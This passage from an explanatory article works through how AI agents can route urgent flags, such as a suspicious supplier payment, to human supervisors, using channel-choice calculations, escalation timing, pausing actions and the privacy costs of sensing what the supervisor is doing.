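| Away from the desk | Routine | None until the person returns (inferred) | Text in a list (inferred) | Add it to the next summary (inferred) |

For someone reading alone in a private office, a chime would work just as well as vibration. In Bovard's experiment, people reading road signs responded faster to a beep than to a vibration and missed neither. Vibration is better in a shared room, and with it the agent doesn't have to change channels when a call begins.

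The evidence on supervisors who are on a call comes from people listening to recordings or spoken directions. A live conversation also requires the supervisor to speak, so they may take longer to respond to a flag.

The entries for manual work rely mainly on studies of people steering cars or tracking targets. Someone packing boxes moves much more, so the vibration motor should be away from the working arm. Loud tools could also make the tone inaudible. For routine flags, *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* cites earlier work which found that a change of physical activity was a good moment to interrupt phone users.

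The entries for a supervisor away from the desk have the weakest support, although the situation is common. Wiberg and Whittaker (2005) cite older studies in which office workers were away from their desks 50% to 90% of the time. Priorities, an email system that Microsoft used internally from 1998, was an early version of this kind of routing. According to the company's page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, the system estimated how harmful a delay in reading each message would be and forwarded only the most urgent ones to a mobile device.

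The format of an urgent message matters as much as its channel. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) divides what an agent can communicate into its current state, its reasons and what it expects to happen. The paper recommends short messages when time is critical, because too much detail may impair performance. For the payment, one line could cover all three: "Supplier's bank details changed overnight, don't match last invoice, payment leaves at 2:32." The invoices can be one click away.

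### When nobody acknowledges the flag

An agent can use a quiet channel first if it has time to try a louder one later. In the worked example, speech was slightly better than vibration for the $3,000 payment. Suppose instead that the agent vibrates first and speaks only if nobody responds. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that the supervisor notices one of the two signals is:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.98) = 0.999

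The agent speaks only 5% of the time, so the expected disruption is $3 + (0.05 × $10) = $3.50. The value is $296.20, compared with $284 for speech alone. Even if a supervisor who missed the vibration had only a 50% chance of noticing the speech, the value would be $289. Starting with speech is worthwhile only when there isn't time for a second attempt.

This approach depends on the agent detecting whether the supervisor noticed the first signal. Separate buttons for "seen" and for the decision would help. Pilots in Latorella's simulator acknowledged text instructions while listening to a recording but took another 24 seconds on average to start carrying them out. An agent that treated this delay as a missed alert would interrupt again unnecessarily.

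For the changed bank details, the agent might send a vibration and a message with two minutes left. If the supervisor hasn't tapped "seen" after 15 seconds, it could repeat the vibration and flash the screen. After another 15 seconds without a tap, it could contact the deputy. If the supervisor has tapped "seen" but made no decision, the agent could send one reminder with 50 seconds left in case they have forgotten. No experiment has tested these intervals.

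Tapping "seen" should stop the signal but leave the flag open, because people may tap just to stop the buzzing. When the deputy or the supervisor decides, the agent should tell the other at once. Otherwise both may investigate the same payment, or each may assume the other has dealt with it.

### Who decides that a flag is urgent?

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of the loss, and the agent raising the flag may estimate it poorly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a personal agent that receives a critical warning from a system at work and a burst of family messages about a school event. The warning comes first unless the messages say that a child is on the way to hospital, so the order depends on the situation rather than the type of signal.

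An agent that handles only payments can't make this comparison, because it has no information about what the other agents have found or what the supervisor is discussing. It would be better for each agent to report when the chance to act ends, what will happen without an answer, and whether anyone can undo it. A shared router could then apply the supervisor's own rules to all four agents.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani built a similar system for email. Their software gave each message an urgency score, and users moved sliders to set which scores counted as low, medium or high. The screen also forecast how many alerts per hour each setting would produce. That forecast would be useful in an office with several agents because supervisors could check, before adopting a broad definition of "urgent", how often it would interrupt them.

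If the agent sends a vibration for the $1.20 question, it wastes $1.86. If it puts the $3,000 payment in the list by mistake, it loses the $282 that a vibration would have been worth. This seems to favour sending a vibration whenever the agent is in doubt.

But the formula treats each flag separately, and people respond less to signals that are mostly false. If pointless vibrations lowered the chance of a response from 95% to 50%, a vibration for the next $3,000 payment would be worth $135 less. Even the effect of frequent but justified interruptions is unsettled. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies of interruption frequency gave inconsistent results.

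The supervisor could correct the router over time by marking whether each urgent flag warranted an interruption. They would also need to review a sample of the flags left in the list, because feedback on alerts alone would not identify urgent flags that the router had treated as routine.

### What the agent does while it waits

An agent that can safely pause an action may not need to interrupt anyone. In the worked example, if the payments agent can hold the $3,000 transfer for an hour and the delay costs the company only $1.20, pausing helps more than any improvement in the alert would, and the best channel changes from speech to the list.

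Automated cars already work this way when they slow to a stop after an unanswered takeover request. But holding a payment can cause problems. A supplier may refuse to ship goods until it is paid, and a fraud check that stops every unusual transfer would soon create more work than it saves. The company should decide in advance which actions an agent may pause and for how long.

For other flags, the agent can draft the work instead of waiting for an answer. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* lists four things an agent can do when it notices something: notify the person, ask a question, draft the work for later review, or stay silent. The report agent could draft the report in dollars, record that assumption, and keep the exchange rate in one place so that switching to euros takes a few seconds. This makes the question easier to postpone. The approach would work poorly for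 merging customer records, where a wrong guess may be hard to undo.

### Hearing loss, age and devices nobody is wearing

A table of channels describes an average supervisor, but people differ in how likely they are to notice a signal. Age-related hearing loss usually affects high-pitched sounds first, and sensitivity to vibration also tends to decline with age. A deaf supervisor needs an agent that never relies on sound, and someone with nerve damage in the hands may need one that doesn't rely on a wristband.

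People's preferences are an unreliable guide to choosing a channel. In *Self-Adaptive Multimodal-Interruption Interfaces*, Arroyo and Selker interrupted 23 people during a computer game with either a brightening lamp or a mouse pad that warmed the hand. Participants acknowledged the light after 5.5 seconds on average and the heat after 9.6. They also made about twice as many wrong turns after the heat, perhaps because some feared a burn. Forty percent still preferred the heat, and participants did no better with the channel they preferred.

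Supervisors could choose when flags reach them, since preference was a better guide to timing in McFarlane's experiment. The system could check which signals they notice by sending a few test alerts during ordinary work. This would give a better estimate than a questionnaire, because the pilots in Callan's experiment misjudged how many alarms they had missed.

If there is a 30% chance that the supervisor isn't wearing the wristband, their chance of noticing a vibration falls from 95% to 66.5%. Speech then becomes the better choice when the expected loss is above about $22, instead of $233. A sensor that detects contact with the skin would remove most of the doubt about whether the band is being worn, and the agent should treat a flat battery as if the band were off. The agent should also tell the supervisor when touch is unavailable, so they don't assume that no vibrations means no flags.

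### What sensing the supervisor costs

To use the routing table, the agent has to determine whether the supervisor is reading, on a call, working with their hands or away. Horvitz and colleagues built systems that inferred this from calendars, keyboard and mouse activity, the program in use and sounds in the room. One version could continually upload a log of the user's activity to a server. The participants had agreed to share their data, but an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer, and a colleague on the other end of a call may not know that the system is using a microphone to detect conversation.

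In the worked example, speech again costs $30 during a call and $5 otherwise, with a 20% chance of a call. For the $3,000 payment, an agent that doesn't know whether the supervisor is on a call would use speech, with an average value of $284. An agent that knows would use vibration during calls, worth $282, and speech at other times, worth $289. Its average is $287.60, a gain of only $3.60 per flag. For the $600 payment, vibration is best whether or not the supervisor is on a call, so knowing adds no value.

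Sensing has other uses, such as finding breakpoints, but the example suggests collecting only what could change the decision. A calling program can report that a call is in progress without sharing audio, and a locked screen suggests the supervisor has left the desk. The supervisor's own computer could combine these signals, send the agents one word, such as "call" or "away", and keep no history.

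Ferreira argues that an assistant with a continuous presence needs explicit authority that the person can revoke, because it could otherwise become surveillance. In an office, the terms of that authority should also bar managers from using the data to measure how hard people work. Supervisors who suspect they are being watched may turn off the sensing or set their status to "busy" all day, which would leave the agent knowing less than if it had asked them.
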